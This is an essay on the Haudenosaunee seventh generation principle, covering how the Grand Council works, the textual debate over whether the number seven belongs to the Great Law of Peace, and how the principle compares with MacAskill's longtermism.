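# The Haudenosaunee Seventh Generation Principle in AI Ethics

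## What the seventh generation principle says

The seventh generation principle is the duty to weigh a decision's effects on people as far ahead as the seventh generation. Most people who cite it credit the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and Tuscarora nations, whom Europeans called the Iroquois. They usually trace it to the Great Law of Peace, the confederacy's oral constitution, though the written version they most often quote lacks the familiar wording. The principle is best known today as an environmental maxim, and writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence have recently taken it up. Among the Haudenosaunee it is part of a working system of government, and its demands are hard to understand without knowing who sits in the council and who can remove its members.

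### The confederacy and its council

Five of the six nations lived in what is now upstate New York when they united, and the Tuscarora joined in about 1722. According to the traditional account in the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy's Creation*, a messenger whom the Haudenosaunee call the Peacemaker travelled from community to community with his helper Hiawatha, taught the laws of peace, and persuaded the chiefs of each nation to join a single league. Most historians date the founding to the 1400s or 1500s, according to the introduction to Hewitt's *Legend of the Founding of the Iroquois League*. Mann and Fields (1997) argue in *A Sign in the Sky* for 31 August 1142, the day of a solar eclipse. The confederacy's own oral historians have given dates from about 1000 BCE to 1390 CE.

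Skilled orators have recited the Great Law for centuries, using belts of wampum (shell beads) as memory aids, according to The Pluralism Project's *Haudenosaunee Iroquois Religion and Politics*. Mann and Fields note that its keepers made no deliberate effort to write it down until the late nineteenth century, and that by then many of the belts had gone missing or perished.

The Grand Council has fifty chiefs, or Hoyaneh. The Onondaga Nation's official page *Chiefs* lists fourteen Onondaga seats, ten Cayuga, nine Mohawk, nine Oneida and eight Seneca. The uneven numbers matter less than they would in a parliament because every chief has an equal voice and the council works towards agreement. Because the Tuscarora joined later, they hold none of the fifty seats and raise their concerns through the Cayuga.

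Each chief's title belongs to a clan mother, the senior woman of a clan, who watches boys grow up and chooses a man based on his conduct. According to the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy Structure*, she looks for honesty, a clear head and knowledge of the confederacy's laws. She also looks for a man with a wife and children, in the belief that he will care for his community as he does for them. Her nation, its brother nation and then the rest of the Grand Council must approve the candidate before he is installed in a Condolence ceremony. Jan Hill, a clan mother at Tyendinaga Mohawk Territory, told the Ontario broadcaster TVO that all the women speak when they meet, and that the men speak from youngest to oldest when the candidate stands before them.

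He then holds office for life unless his clan mother removes him. If he acts selfishly or neglects the people, she warns him. If he continues, she takes away the deer antlers that mark his authority, and he no longer sits in council. Only the Tadodaho, the presiding Onondaga chief, has no clan mother. The other Onondaga chiefs choose him with the advice of all forty-nine clan mothers.

The council considers each question in a fixed order. The Onondaga, as keepers of the fire, open the meeting with thanks and announce the issue. The Mohawk and Seneca, the Elder Brothers, debate it first, then pass their decision "across the fire" to the Oneida and Cayuga, the Younger Brothers. The Younger Brothers reach their own decision and return the matter to the Elder Brothers for confirmation. The Onondaga then confirm what the two sides have agreed, or settle the matter if the two sides disagree. They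 may object to an agreed plan only if they think it breaks the Great Law. The Onondaga Nation runs its own council similarly. Its fourteen chiefs sit on three benches, and each bench must agree before it passes a decision to the next. Once all three have agreed, people say that the chiefs are "Of One Mind".

This council still meets. In 1924 the Canadian government imposed an elected council on the Six Nations of the Grand River, in Ontario, and refused to deal with the chiefs there. TVO reports that the confederacy carried on.

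### A duty that comes with the office

The best-known statement of the principle comes from Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, which means a clan officer who looks after its ceremonies and teachings. Lyons brought Haudenosaunee ideas to a wide public. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Chief Oren Lyons* records that he led a delegation of American Indian leaders to meet President Bush in 1991 and organised a confederacy delegation to the United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro the next year. In *Scanno*, a speech at Pace University, Lyons (2010) repeated what he said the Peacemaker told the first chiefs. When they sat in council for the people's welfare, they were to "think not of yourself, or of your family, or even your generation", but to "make your decisions on behalf of the seventh generation coming", and to defend and protect those people so that they might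 enjoy what the living enjoy. Lyons extended the concern to animals, trees and fish.

He called this a "mandate" of the council of chiefs and a discussion of responsible leadership. The Onondaga Nation likewise lists looking seven generations ahead among chiefs' responsibilities, along with protecting the people who live within the law. A new chief hears his duties as he stands to take the title, according to *Haudenosaunee Confederacy* (2021), and his clan mother holds him to them afterwards. So in this form the principle is a duty of office, like a trustee's duty to a beneficiary or a judge's duty to set friendship aside.

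The Peacemaker's instruction applies to chiefs when they sit in council, and much of it concerns what they must disregard. A general moral rule would bind everyone in everything they did, including a family deciding how to heat its house. A father does nothing wrong by thinking first of his own children, but a chief who does so in council has failed at his work. Lyons wished that the leaders of the world would adopt the practice, which would still limit it to leaders.

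The standard Lyons gave, that the unborn should enjoy what the living enjoy, mostly requires knowledge of the present. A chief can know what his people enjoy now, such as clean water or land of their own, and refuse to sacrifice it. The instruction doesn't require a council to predict the state of the world seven generations on and judge plans by that forecast. No council in 1850 could have made such a forecast for the 2020s.

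Chiefs cannot defend people from a harm they do not anticipate, so they still have to guess at some consequences, and the instruction does not explain how. The future people whom the duty protects also cannot complain if a chief breaches it. The clan mother can, and her power to remove a chief makes the duty more enforceable than a maxim. But the confederacy's account of removal refers to selfishness and failure to act for the people's benefit, not specifically to the seventh generation.

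### Three ways of counting

At Pace, Lyons named only the seventh generation. Taken literally, this means a council should consider only how its decision will affect that generation (the seventh-only reading). But PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865* quotes him giving the same instruction "on behalf of the seven generations coming", which means the council owes something to each generation from its own children onwards (the all-seven reading). Lyons seems not to have treated the difference as important. At Pace he also spoke of "each generation waiting its time", which suggests that a chief must look as far ahead as the seventh generation and consider the six before it too.

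The centred reading departs much further from both. It counts seven generations from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren, with oneself in the middle. Its best-known defender was Vine Deloria Jr., a citizen of the Standing Rock Sioux. In *A Tribute to Vine Deloria, Jr*, David E. Wilkins, a political scientist and citizen of the Lumbee Nation, judged him arguably the ablest spokesman for Indigenous nationhood in the twentieth century. Deloria's argument comes second-hand from Wilkins's "How to Honor the Seven Generations", which the news outlet ICT, then called Indian Country Today, published on 18 June 2015, about ten years after Deloria's death.

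By this account, Deloria found the romantic popular version extremely annoying. Someone had explained to him that the seven generations people must protect and revere are those to which they are most closely connected. Wilkins reasons that many people will know someone from each generation between their great-grandparents and their great-grandchildren during their lives, and that stories, songs and photographs connect those who never meet. People are accountable to these seven generations because of such ties, "not some imagined futuristic peoples two hundred years down the road". Wilkins adds that counting generations in both directions from one's own dispels the harmful myth of the mystical Native who sees all. The people he describes planned ahead by tending families and clans, with each generation teaching, learning from and protecting the three before it, its own, and the three after.

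Wilkins had in mind a current dispute over Native governments expelling their own citizens. About seventy governments had removed individuals or whole families from their citizenship rolls, in some cases for reasons he accepts, such as fraud, and in others out of greed or political rivalry. Some of the people removed were already dead. He argues that a leader who counts generations only forwards owes nothing to predecessors and has only a vague idea of the people to come, which makes it easy to expel citizens.

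The centred reading also changes who bears the duty. Wilkins assigns this duty to every member of every generation, as an obligation of kinship, whereas Lyons described an instruction to people in office. The two men were therefore probably not disagreeing about the same text. Deloria was not Haudenosaunee, so his count is poor evidence of what Haudenosaunee chiefs are told when they take their titles, but it does suggest that "seven generations" names more than one teaching.

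If a generation lasts 25 years, the seventh generation ahead arrives about 175 years from now, and great-grandchildren arrive after 75. Wilkins's "two hundred years" corresponds to generations of between 28 and 29 years. The centred reading also covers 175 years, but 75 of them are in the past and 25 are the living generation's.

These figures mark when a generation is born. A great-grandchild born in year 75 who lives to 80 dies in year 155, so the practical difference between looking 75 and 175 years ahead is smaller than it first appears, though there is still a difference.

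Suppose a council must decide whether to accept a waste dump at one of three sites. At the quarry, the lining will hold for 170 years, and then waste will leak into the groundwater permanently. At the marsh, the waste will foul the wells from year 30 until it has broken down in year 90. The hill is safe for as long as anyone can foresee, but the dump would cover the graves of the council members' great-grandparents.

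| Site | Seventh-only reading | All-seven reading | Centred reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry (leaks from year 170) | Counts against it | Counts against it | No objection: the great-grandchildren have died |
| Marsh (leaks from year 30 to year 90) | No objection: the water is clean by year 175 | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Hill (covers the graves) | No objection | No objection | Counts against it |

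The marsh case shows why hardly anyone could hold the seventh-only reading literally, since it would let a council poison its own grandchildren. The quarry case is the serious difficulty for Deloria's side, because a duty that extends only along chains of acquaintance doesn't cover harms that arrive after those chains end. A defender could reply that the great-grandchildren will have great-grandchildren of their own to protect, so each generation will pass the duty on. But by then the dump will be in the ground, and the people who inherit the duty may be unable to move it. The hill case shows something that counting generations forward leaves out entirely.

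### Lakota and Anishinaabe teachings

Other Native nations have their own seven-generation teachings. In *Rebuilding Healthy Nations*, Lyons said of Nike's N7 shoe, named for the seventh generation, that the company had taken up the philosophy "of all of our nations", before turning to the instructions that Haudenosaunee leaders receive. Deloria's Standing Rock is a Sioux nation, and Lakota people, who are Sioux, have a seven-generation teaching that some of them have applied to building computers.

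The Anishinaabe, a group of Great Lakes peoples that includes the Ojibwe, Odawa and Potawatomi, have a kinship term that fits the centred count well. In Ojibwe, *aanikobijigan* means both a great-grandparent and a great-grandchild, the two ends of Deloria's seven generations, three back from oneself and three forward. Anton Treuer's *Aanikobijigan and Seven Generations Thinking in Ojibwe Culture* presents the word as joining people across seven generations. A kinship term cannot by itself prove an old rule about decisions, but this one does show that Ojibwe speakers class the two relatives together, which English speakers do not.

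Whyte (2018), in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, builds a method of deliberation on the same word. Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, learned from the knowledge-keeper Sherry Copenace and from Dylan Miner that the word means ancestor and descendant at the same time. On this view, people can think of themselves as living alongside past and future relatives, and can hold what Whyte calls a counterfactual dialogue with them. They ask how their ancestors would interpret the present situation and what they would advise, then ask the same questions of future generations. Whyte grants that the answers are speculative, but they help the living decide what they ought to do.

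Anishinaabe usage includes a forward count as well as the centred one. Treuer also defines seven generations thinking as concern for people seven generations into the future. He recalls Ojibwe ancestors who, seven generations ago, faced treaty negotiations and the loss of land, and asked what their descendants would need. Their answers included self-rule, land, clean water and language, and Treuer expects the next seven generations to need much the same. This partly answers Wilkins's complaint that people who count forwards owe nothing to those before them, because people who think seven generations ahead can also see that their ancestors did the same for them, and may feel they owe those ancestors something.

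*Anishinaabe time* (Awâsis, 2020) examines a dispute over Line 9, an oil pipeline in the Great Lakes region. Anishinaabe opponents fought a plan to reverse its flow between 2012 and 2017. Awâsis studied documents from Canada's National Energy Board, which reviewed the plan, and interviewed 26 people. The opponents' timeframe included seven generations before the present and seven after it, about 175 years in each direction. The board's timeframe, according to Awâsis's analysis, was the current generation.

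## Whether the principle comes from the Great Law of Peace

Lyons credits the seventh generation principle to the founder of the confederacy. "The Peacemaker taught us about the Seven Generations", he says in the passage that PBS quotes, before he repeats the instruction to the chiefs. The usual written version of the Great Law contains no such instruction. Lyons and other Haudenosaunee speakers treat the principle as an original teaching passed down orally. Peter Wood, in *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, an essay for the National Association of Scholars, an American organisation of academics, suspects that it is a modern myth. The Great Law may also have long included a duty to the unborn, with the number seven added in recent times.

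### The case for each account

Lyons places the instruction in the founding story. In a talk on the Schumacher Center for a New Economics website, he describes how the Peacemaker uprooted a great tree, asked the nations to cast down their weapons, and replaced the war chiefs with a council for the people's welfare. He says the council's instructions included counseling for the seventh generation, who "should be foremost in your mind". Lyons made the same claim about the leaders' instructions at the United Nations, in a speech that *First Peoples and the Land*, a Manitoba Education school worksheet, dates to April 1998.

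The Seneca historian John Mohawk also traced seven generations to the Peacemaker, but through a different part of the teaching. The Peacemaker brought three ideas, which translators usually call peace, power and righteousness. Williams (2019), in *Thursday Thinkpiece*, quotes Mohawk's description of righteousness as what people reach by thinking together from the assumption that a sane world must give children a safe environment "seven generations into the future".

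The *Thinkpiece* is an excerpt from a long study of the Great Law by Kayanesenh Paul Williams, a lawyer who has worked for Indigenous nations for forty years. The root of the law's name, *yoyanere*, means good, correct, a path and welfare all at once, and English has no equivalent. Williams argues that a law with that idea at its core tends to work from principle rather than detail. Someone who has learned such a law by hearing it recited wouldn't expect to find every duty in the numbered clauses of an English text. Williams, a specialist in this law, counts the duty to future generations as part of it. The full study, *Kayanerenkó:wa* (2018), has a heading "Considering the Coming Seven Generations" in its part on the constitution, close to the headings on chiefs' life terms and their removal.

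Wood begins by suggesting that readers search the Great Law online for "seventh". They will find funeral speeches, a sign to keep visitors away from an empty house and a ban on chestnut wood in the council fire, but nothing about a seventh generation. Wood grants that the text tells chiefs to consider people not yet born, but he finds that advice bland and notes that Edmund Burke and many other philosophers have offered it too. He thinks someone either misremembered another passage that mentions the number seven or made up the seventh-generation rule.

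He supports this with two arguments. First, people like to credit strangers with interesting customs. Herodotus wrote that the Persians debated serious matters once drunk and once sober, and Tacitus told the same story about the Germans. Second, he argues in a satirical dialogue that the Haudenosaunee waged wars of extermination on the Neutral and Erie nations, which doesn't fit the image of a council of gentle ecologists.

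Neither of these is a strong objection. Herodotus and Tacitus described foreigners, whereas Lyons described his own council. And a people can take great care of its own descendants while destroying its neighbours. The Parker version provides for both, since its duty to the unborn concerns "the future Nation", and other sections set out how to conquer nations that refuse the Great Peace. Wood's textual point is much harder to answer, and he made it cautiously. He wrote without access to his library, allowed that there might be a real tradition, "perhaps among the Iroquois themselves", and asked whether anyone had evidence of it from before European contact or from the colonial period.

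On the middle account, Wood's search result is correct but doesn't expose a myth. If the Great Law already tells chiefs to put their own interests aside and think of the unborn, a speaker who says "the seventh generation" where an older one said "the coming generations" gets the number wrong but still describes the duty correctly. This argument depends on how closely the older wording matches the principle.

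### What the written versions contain

Arthur C. Parker, the archaeologist of the New York State Museum, printed two versions of the Great Law in *The Constitution of the Five Nations* (1916), from manuscripts found in 1910 on the Six Nations reserve in Ontario. Seth Newhouse, a Mohawk, had compiled one of the versions, which supplies the 117 numbered sections that people now quote as the Parker version. The text circulates online in a copy that Gerald Murphy prepared, with a preface headed *About the Iroquois Constitution*.

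A search of that copy finds "seven" twice and "seventh" not at all. Both times the number describes a chief's skin, which must be "seven spans" thick so that anger and criticism will not get through it. Section 24 lists this among the qualities of all chiefs, and section 28 repeats it in the speech the council makes to a new chief as it crowns him with deer's antlers. The council also tells him to cast self-interest "into oblivion" in all his deliberations and to heed his nephews and nieces when they warn him. Six sentences after mentioning his skin, it tells him to think of "the coming generations" as well as the present one, including people "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground".

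Section 28 is very close to what Lyons says the Peacemaker taught. Both are instructions to chiefs about their work in council, and both rule out self-interest before turning to the unborn. Lyons also uses the same image, saying that people plant their feet carefully on the earth because the faces of future generations are looking up from beneath the ground. He may have learned it from recitations or from Parker's book, which has been in print since before he was born. But section 28 doesn't mention seven generations, or Lyons's standard that the unborn should enjoy what the living enjoy now. Two other sections mention descendants, again without a number. In section 57 the chiefs are to work "for the interest of future generations", and section 61 provides for a calamity that threatens "the generations rising and living".

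The Six Nations council itself produced Parker's other manuscript, the Chiefs' version. In it, the Peacemaker charges the chiefs to have skin "seven spreads of the hands" thick, measured from the thumb to the tip of the longest finger, so that no blade can pierce it. The text repeatedly mentions grandchildren, who will live in peace forever if the new order prospers and sink into poverty and disgrace if the chiefs quarrel. The chiefs drop their weapons into a deep chasm so that their grandchildren will never see them again.

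In the condolence ceremony, the speakers remind the chiefs that a niece and a nephew are watching them, and that the niece may see a chief taking a course "whereby your children may suffer ruin or a calamity". He must then listen to her and return to his duties. This is the closest either text comes to making harm to descendants a reason for correcting a chief. But the passage does not specify a number of generations, and the Chiefs' version never mentions the seventh generation.

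The skin does suggest how the number might be used. Seven hand-spans, well over a metre, meant thicker than any knife could reach, and nobody took it as a measurement. Newhouse also gave Hiawatha seven daughters, where the Chiefs' version has three. For a speaker used to this style, "the seventh generation" could easily mean people as far off as anyone can picture. That would fit the middle account and, equally, an old oral formula that neither manuscript preserved.

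These two manuscripts are among about forty versions of the founding story that scholars count, and Wood tested only the Parker version. One of the fullest comes from John Arthur Gibson, a chief who had helped review the Chiefs' version. In 1912 he dictated the law in Onondaga to the anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser. His account went unpublished until 1992, when the linguist Hanni Woodbury released *Concerning the League*, a translation she made with the Onondaga speakers Reg Henry and Harry Webster.

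Williams also quotes a recitation of the scene in which the Peacemaker explains his three ideas to the Mohawks. He says that people will respect each other as though they were one person, that the nations will join hands so that families can continue, and that the killing will stop. He mentions descendants but no number. John Mohawk's "seven generations" comes from a modern explanation of the same three ideas. A teacher explaining the law to a new audience could easily have added the number, but Mohawk may have known it from another part of the tradition.

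### Where the popular sentence came from

The best-known wording begins "In our every deliberation, we must consider the impact of our decisions" and ends with the next seven generations. Seventh Generation, a Vermont company that has sold nappies, detergent and paper towels since 1988, helped spread it. Wood quotes a story that Jeffrey Hollender, then the company's president, told the magazine *Fast Company*. Hollender said that a Native American woman who worked at Seventh Generation when it was starting knew the sentence as "the words of the Great Law" and suggested the company's name. He did not name her or say where she had learned it.

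The company cannot have invented the idea, because Lyons had put it in print eight years earlier. His four-page essay *An Iroquois perspective* (1980) appeared in *American Indian Environments*, edited by Christopher Vecsey and Robert Venables. Lyons calls looking ahead one of the first mandates given to the chiefs, who must relate every decision to "the welfare and well-being of the seventh generation to come". He asks where leaders are taking those people and what they will have. This is the earliest dated printing of the idea traced so far. Wood mentions Lyons only for an interview with the broadcaster Bill Moyers, and readers who start there will think the idea is newer than it is. The interview is probably the hour-long PBS documentary that the Harvard Kennedy School dates to 1991.

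A longer version of the sentence adds that considering the seventh generation may require skin as thick as the bark of a pine. Wood found this version on Wikipedia, which cited only Hollender. The addition seems odd on its own but makes more sense when compared with section 28.

| Wording | The chief's skin | The people to come |
|---|---|---|
| Parker version, section 28 (1916) | Seven spans thick | The coming generations and the unborn |
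| Chiefs' version (1916) | Seven spreads of the hands thick | Children and grandchildren |
| Lyons's sentence (1980) | Not mentioned | The seventh generation |
| The company's sentence | Not mentioned | The next seven generations |
| The pine-bark sentence | As thick as pine bark | The seventh generation |

The pine-bark sentence and the antler speech in section 28 both combine thick skin with concern for future people, and a writer would have little reason to join the two without knowing the speech. The opening, "In our every deliberation", also resembles the speech's "In all of your deliberations". However, the number seven describes the thickness of the skin in the speech and the number of generations in the pine-bark sentence. Most likely, somebody paraphrased section 28 from memory, perhaps with Lyons's phrase in mind as well, so Wood's guess about a misremembered detail is probably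 right about the popular sentence.

It is less persuasive about the principle. Lyons was a faithkeeper discussing his own council's duties, and nothing suggests that he got the number from misreading a passage about skin. Williams also puts "Thick Skins" under its own heading, well apart from the one on the coming seven generations, which would be strange if the passage on generations were a garbled version of the one on skins.

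False quotations from the Great Law circulate. Murphy became interested in the subject after reading in *The Genius of the People* that the Iroquois constitution began "We the people, to form a union". He searched the writings on the Iroquois but never found the sentence. He still believed that the confederacy had strongly influenced the American Constitution. Similarly, one can reject the slogan about deliberations as a quotation and still accept the duty to future generations.

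### What silence shows, and what would settle the matter

The significance of the missing number depends on how faithfully the manuscripts record what reciters knew, and they certainly leave things out. In his earlier manuscripts, Newhouse called the confederacy the "long house", the image from which the Haudenosaunee take their name. According to Parker, he later replaced the term with "confederacy" because some older chiefs associated "long house" with the newer religion of the prophet Handsome Lake. Albert Cusick, an Onondaga-Tuscarora expert on the law, then spent more than a month correcting Newhouse's English, until he judged it about as accurate as a free translation could be. A reader with only this text might wrongly conclude that the confederacy never thought of itself as a longhouse.

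The duty to the unborn is a second example. In the Chiefs' version, patience and good will follow the charge to have thick skin, and the passage does not mention the unborn as faces beneath the ground, but nobody would infer from this that Newhouse invented the faces.

Still, the chiefs who compiled their own version were setting down their law for others to read, and they recorded that a chief's skin should be seven hand-spreads thick. It would be surprising if they remembered that detail but forgot the more important mention of seven generations. The two manuscripts are not fully independent, since both came from the same reserve and Cusick worked on both. But if seven generations had been a central part of the installation speech in 1900, one of the manuscripts would probably have included it.

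Lyons's testimony is good evidence that Onondaga chiefs now hear this teaching, but poor evidence of when they began to. If someone added the number in 1930, a faithkeeper who learned it as a young man would pass it on in good faith as the Peacemaker's own. Lyons's account of the founding also differs from the Parker version on war chiefs. He says the Peacemaker did away with them, whereas sections 36 and 37 give each of the five nations one and list their titles. So he is not simply repeating the printed text. He may be following a separate oral tradition, or simplifying for an audience that wants to hear about peace.

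The number could also be recent and still belong to the Great Law. Section 16 lets the council change the law, which is called "adding to the rafters." If the chiefs had adopted the seventh generation this way, it would bind them as fully as anything the Peacemaker laid down. But nobody in the dispute has pointed to such a decision, and Lyons's claim is about the founding.

On the present evidence, the middle account fits best. The Great Law already included a duty to the unborn when Newhouse wrote it down, and that duty fell on chiefs in council. No dated source before 1980 gives the number seven. The number could well be older, particularly as the Ojibwe and Lakota have their own seven-generation teachings, and Haudenosaunee speakers might have borrowed it from them or passed it to them.

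Gibson's 1912 recitation is the best place to look for an earlier record of the principle. It is a long text in Onondaga that predates the modern environmental movement by half a century. A clear reference there to the seventh generation would refute the claim that the principle is a modern myth. An early Newhouse draft, *Constitution of the Five Nation Indians Confederation*, is in the Smithsonian Institution, and comparing it with Parker's text would show what he and Cusick changed.

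Colonial records could contain much earlier evidence of the principle. Parker notes that Haudenosaunee leaders often quoted the law in speeches that French and British writers recorded. In 1755 the Mohawk leader known as King Hendrick told Sir William Johnson, a British official, about the five arrows bound together. The same image appears in section 57, so that part of the law was recorded 155 years before the manuscripts were discovered. A speech of that age about the seventh generation would be similar evidence for the principle. It would not show that the principle dates back to the Peacemaker, who lived before anyone in the region kept written records, but it would answer Wood's question about the colonial period.

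Proving that the number is modern would be harder. Finding more manuscripts that don't mention it would make an old origin less likely but wouldn't rule it out. A historian would need evidence of the number being added, such as two recordings of the same reciter, made decades apart, with the number only in the later one.

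## How the principle compares with longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill cites both the Great Law and Oren Lyons in support of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill teaches at Oxford, helped coin the word around 2017, and is a leader of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. The three premises of his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* are that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that people alive now can make their lives better.

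To argue that future people count, MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the pieces, the hiker should clear them up, whether the injury is a week or a century away. He estimates the number of future people from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. If humans last as long and the population stays at its present size, about 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. As evidence that people today can affect them, he points out that carbon dioxide levels will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to normal.

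He argues that future people matter significantly, and that there may be a great many of them. He accepts that close relationships, and debts to people who have helped us, can justify extra concern for the living, so he doesn't ask people to give every future person the same weight as their own children.

### What MacAskill takes from the Haudenosaunee

MacAskill cites the Haudenosaunee in arguing that concern for future generations is common sense in many traditions. He finds a "particularly clear statement" of this concern in the Great Law, which tells the chiefs to "have always in view not only the present but also the coming generations". He adds that Lyons phrases this as a "seventh-generation" principle, and quotes him asking whether a decision will benefit the seventh generation.

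The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future cite the Parker version of the Great Law, in Murphy's online copy, for the words about coming generations, and Lyons's 1980 essay for the words about the seventh generation. MacAskill therefore avoids the common mistake of attributing the number seven to the Great Law, though he doesn't mention the dispute about where it came from.

However, his quotation from section 28 stops before the words "the unborn of the future Nation". Readers of the book will probably take the instruction to be about future people in general, but it describes a chief's duty to his own people.

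### Forerunner or rival

The principle can reasonably be called a forerunner of longtermism. Haudenosaunee chiefs and longtermists both think that people who don't yet exist have a claim on decisions made now, and both treat the living as trustees for them. A briefing in Time on MacAskill's book calls the seventh-generation approach "a great example" of the same idea. On this view, MacAskill has extended an old duty because people who can alter the climate for a hundred thousand years should look further ahead than people who could only clear a forest.

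But neither Lyons nor the Parker version argues that the unborn matter more because there will be more of them. A chief would owe the same care to a seventh generation of five hundred people as to one of fifty thousand. MacAskill thinks a common belief becomes "a moral revolution" largely because so many people could live in the future.

Christopher MacDonald, a translator in South Wales, thinks the Seventh Generation Principle and longtermism are opposed. In Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) ‘Longtermism’* (2023), he recalls losing his initial enthusiasm for longtermism within minutes of first reading about it. He believes the Haudenosaunee thought about the seventh generation less to produce sustainable outcomes than to strengthen the bonds between the living, the dead and the unborn of one land. Those bonds helped them agree on what was right at the time.

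Longtermists, as he describes them, assign a value to each of 10<sup>58</sup> hypothetical people and conclude that the troubles of the eight billion people alive now hardly matter. The people who do this calculation are rich, and others bear the consequences. He quotes one longtermist who called past catastrophes "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and another who thought that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

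MacDonald rightly warns readers that his account is "going to be slanted". Those two remarks come from Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead, whose work influenced longtermism, not from MacAskill. He also repeats, without a source, a story that Haudenosaunee councils had a spokesperson for future generations. No single chief has that job, because all fifty share the duty. His chain of seven generations within physical reach actually contains nine, from a great-great-grandparent to a great-great-grandchild.

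His main point doesn't depend on these details. It is close to the centred reading. Wilkins, who defends that reading, objected to duties towards imagined people two hundred years away and would presumably object more strongly to duties towards people a million years away.

*What We Owe the Future*, a critical essay with the same title as MacAskill's book, adds the political objection that anyone who claims to act for trillions of unborn people is a trustee whom no beneficiary can dismiss. According to the essay, Elon Musk has defended his accumulation of capital, media platforms and satellite networks as necessary to save humanity from a bad long-run future. A Haudenosaunee chief who acts selfishly, by contrast, has to answer to his clan mother. Longtermists could support a similar check on their own trustees, but MacAskill's three premises don't provide one.

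### How far ahead to look

The 175 years until the seventh generation are 0.0175% of the million years in MacAskill's example. On his assumptions, about 14 billion of the 80 trillion future people will be born within those 175 years.

A defender of the principle can reply, as with the quarry dump, that each generation looks ahead in its turn, so the chain has no end. But the chain protects people only if the last chance to prevent a harm comes no more than 175 years before the harm. Suppose a council buries waste in containers that will last 500 years. The council of year 325 will have a duty to dig the waste up, because the leak will be just within its horizon. If nobody can reach the waste once the shaft is sealed, that council will be too late to prevent the leak, and the council that sealed the shaft had no duty to look so far ahead.

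Looking only seven generations ahead can also fail to prevent slow losses. If each generation lets 1% of its farmland wash away because it considers a 7% loss over seven generations too small to worry about, less than 2% of the land will remain after ten thousand years. Lyons's standard, that the unborn should enjoy what the living enjoy, forbids even the first 1%, but it prevents the decline only if each generation remembers how much land there used to be.

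Most harms become apparent sooner than those from the waste in the shaft. MacAskill cites a projection that the sea will rise by about 0.75 metres by 2100 and by ten to twenty metres over ten thousand years. The larger rise would put most of Shanghai and New York below sea level. A council looking 175 years ahead would already have reason to object to the emissions causing the rise, though it might underestimate the damage and accept it for the sake of growth.

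Seven generations may not be a limit. *peacemaking flows*, an essay on the Great Law, quotes Williams's explanation that people who consider the seventh generation must send their thoughts beyond what they can physically see, "downstream and around the bend in the river". On this reading, a council that knew its waste would leak in year 500 would have to consider the leak, and the disagreement with longtermism about how far ahead to look would be much smaller.

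### How much a distant harm counts

Governments often use a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. At 3%, a harm 175 years away, in the seventh generation, counts for 1/1.03<sup>175</sup>, or about 0.6%, of the same harm today, so a thousand deaths then would count for fewer than six now. Neither Lyons, who wants the seventh generation foremost in chiefs' minds, nor MacAskill could accept this.

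Economists have reasons for discounting money. In the standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, the discount rate is *δ* + *ηg*. The term *δ* combines the risk that a catastrophe will prevent the benefit with a plain preference for having things sooner, *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about 32 times richer in 175 years, so losing a hundred dollars will matter less to them, though a death will matter just as much. Longtermists generally object only to the plain preference for having things sooner, and a follower of Lyons could say the same.

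MacDonald's emphasis on kinship causes a problem. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that if people may favour their closer relatives, they may also give each generation less weight than the one before it. The share of a person's genes that a descendant inherits halves with every generation and is 1/128, or 0.8%, by the seventh. If concern shrank at the same rate, the discount rate would be about 2.8% a year. So if the duty depended entirely on closeness, the seventh generation could count for almost as little as it does in government economists' calculations.

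The Peacemaker's instruction, by contrast, binds a chief because of his office, regardless of whom he cares about. On this point Lyons is closer to MacAskill than to MacDonald.

### Whom the duty covers

Section 28 concerns the unborn of one nation, but Lyons, who begins with a people and its land, extends the duty to everyone else. *We Are the Seventh Generation*, from the Schumacher Center for New Economics, quotes a 1991 interview in which he said that human beings had to give up national borders, racism and apartheid, and think "in real terms, for that seventh generation".

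MacAskill begins by comparing future people to strangers. He imagines that explorers discover Atlantis, a civilisation on the sea floor that our waste has been poisoning. We would have no ties to the Atlanteans and owe them nothing for past help, yet we should still consider how we affect them. He thinks the same is true of future people. The comparison leaves out what MacDonald and Wilkins care about most, that future people are family.

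Neither approach depends on identifying particular future people, which matters because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If governments had passed serious climate laws in 1990, different people would be born in 2050, so the people who are born then cannot say that the laws would have made them better off. A chief's duty is to whoever turns out to be the seventh generation, much as a trustee can hold property for unborn heirs.

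The principle and longtermism differ most over people who might never exist. Many longtermists accept the total view, on which adding a happy person makes the world better, other things being equal. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, gives the example of a world of 100 people who each have 100 units of happiness. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000. Adding 20,000 people with one unit each would bring it to 30,000, so the total view favours adding them. A chief who wanted the unborn to enjoy what the living enjoy would instead double the happiness of the original 100. His duty to future generations does not include increasing their number.

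The same review describes a World A, where 20 billion people live at once, ruin the planet and die out, and a World B, where a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, 10 billion in all. The reviewers expect MacAskill to prefer World A. If all the lives are equally good, the total view does favour World A, but only because the example limits World B to 10 billion people. Longtermists want humanity to survive because trillions of people could follow. A chief applying the Seventh Generation Principle could reject World A without comparing the number of lives, because it has no seventh generation.

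### Whether anyone can know

Wood thinks the seventh-generation standard works only as a figure of speech, because nobody can know the long-term consequences of most actions. The same objection applies to longtermism. Americans enjoy the Interstate highways because an earlier generation chose economic expansion. Wood suggests that if that generation had left its resources untouched for posterity, the seventh generation might have seen "culpable negligence".

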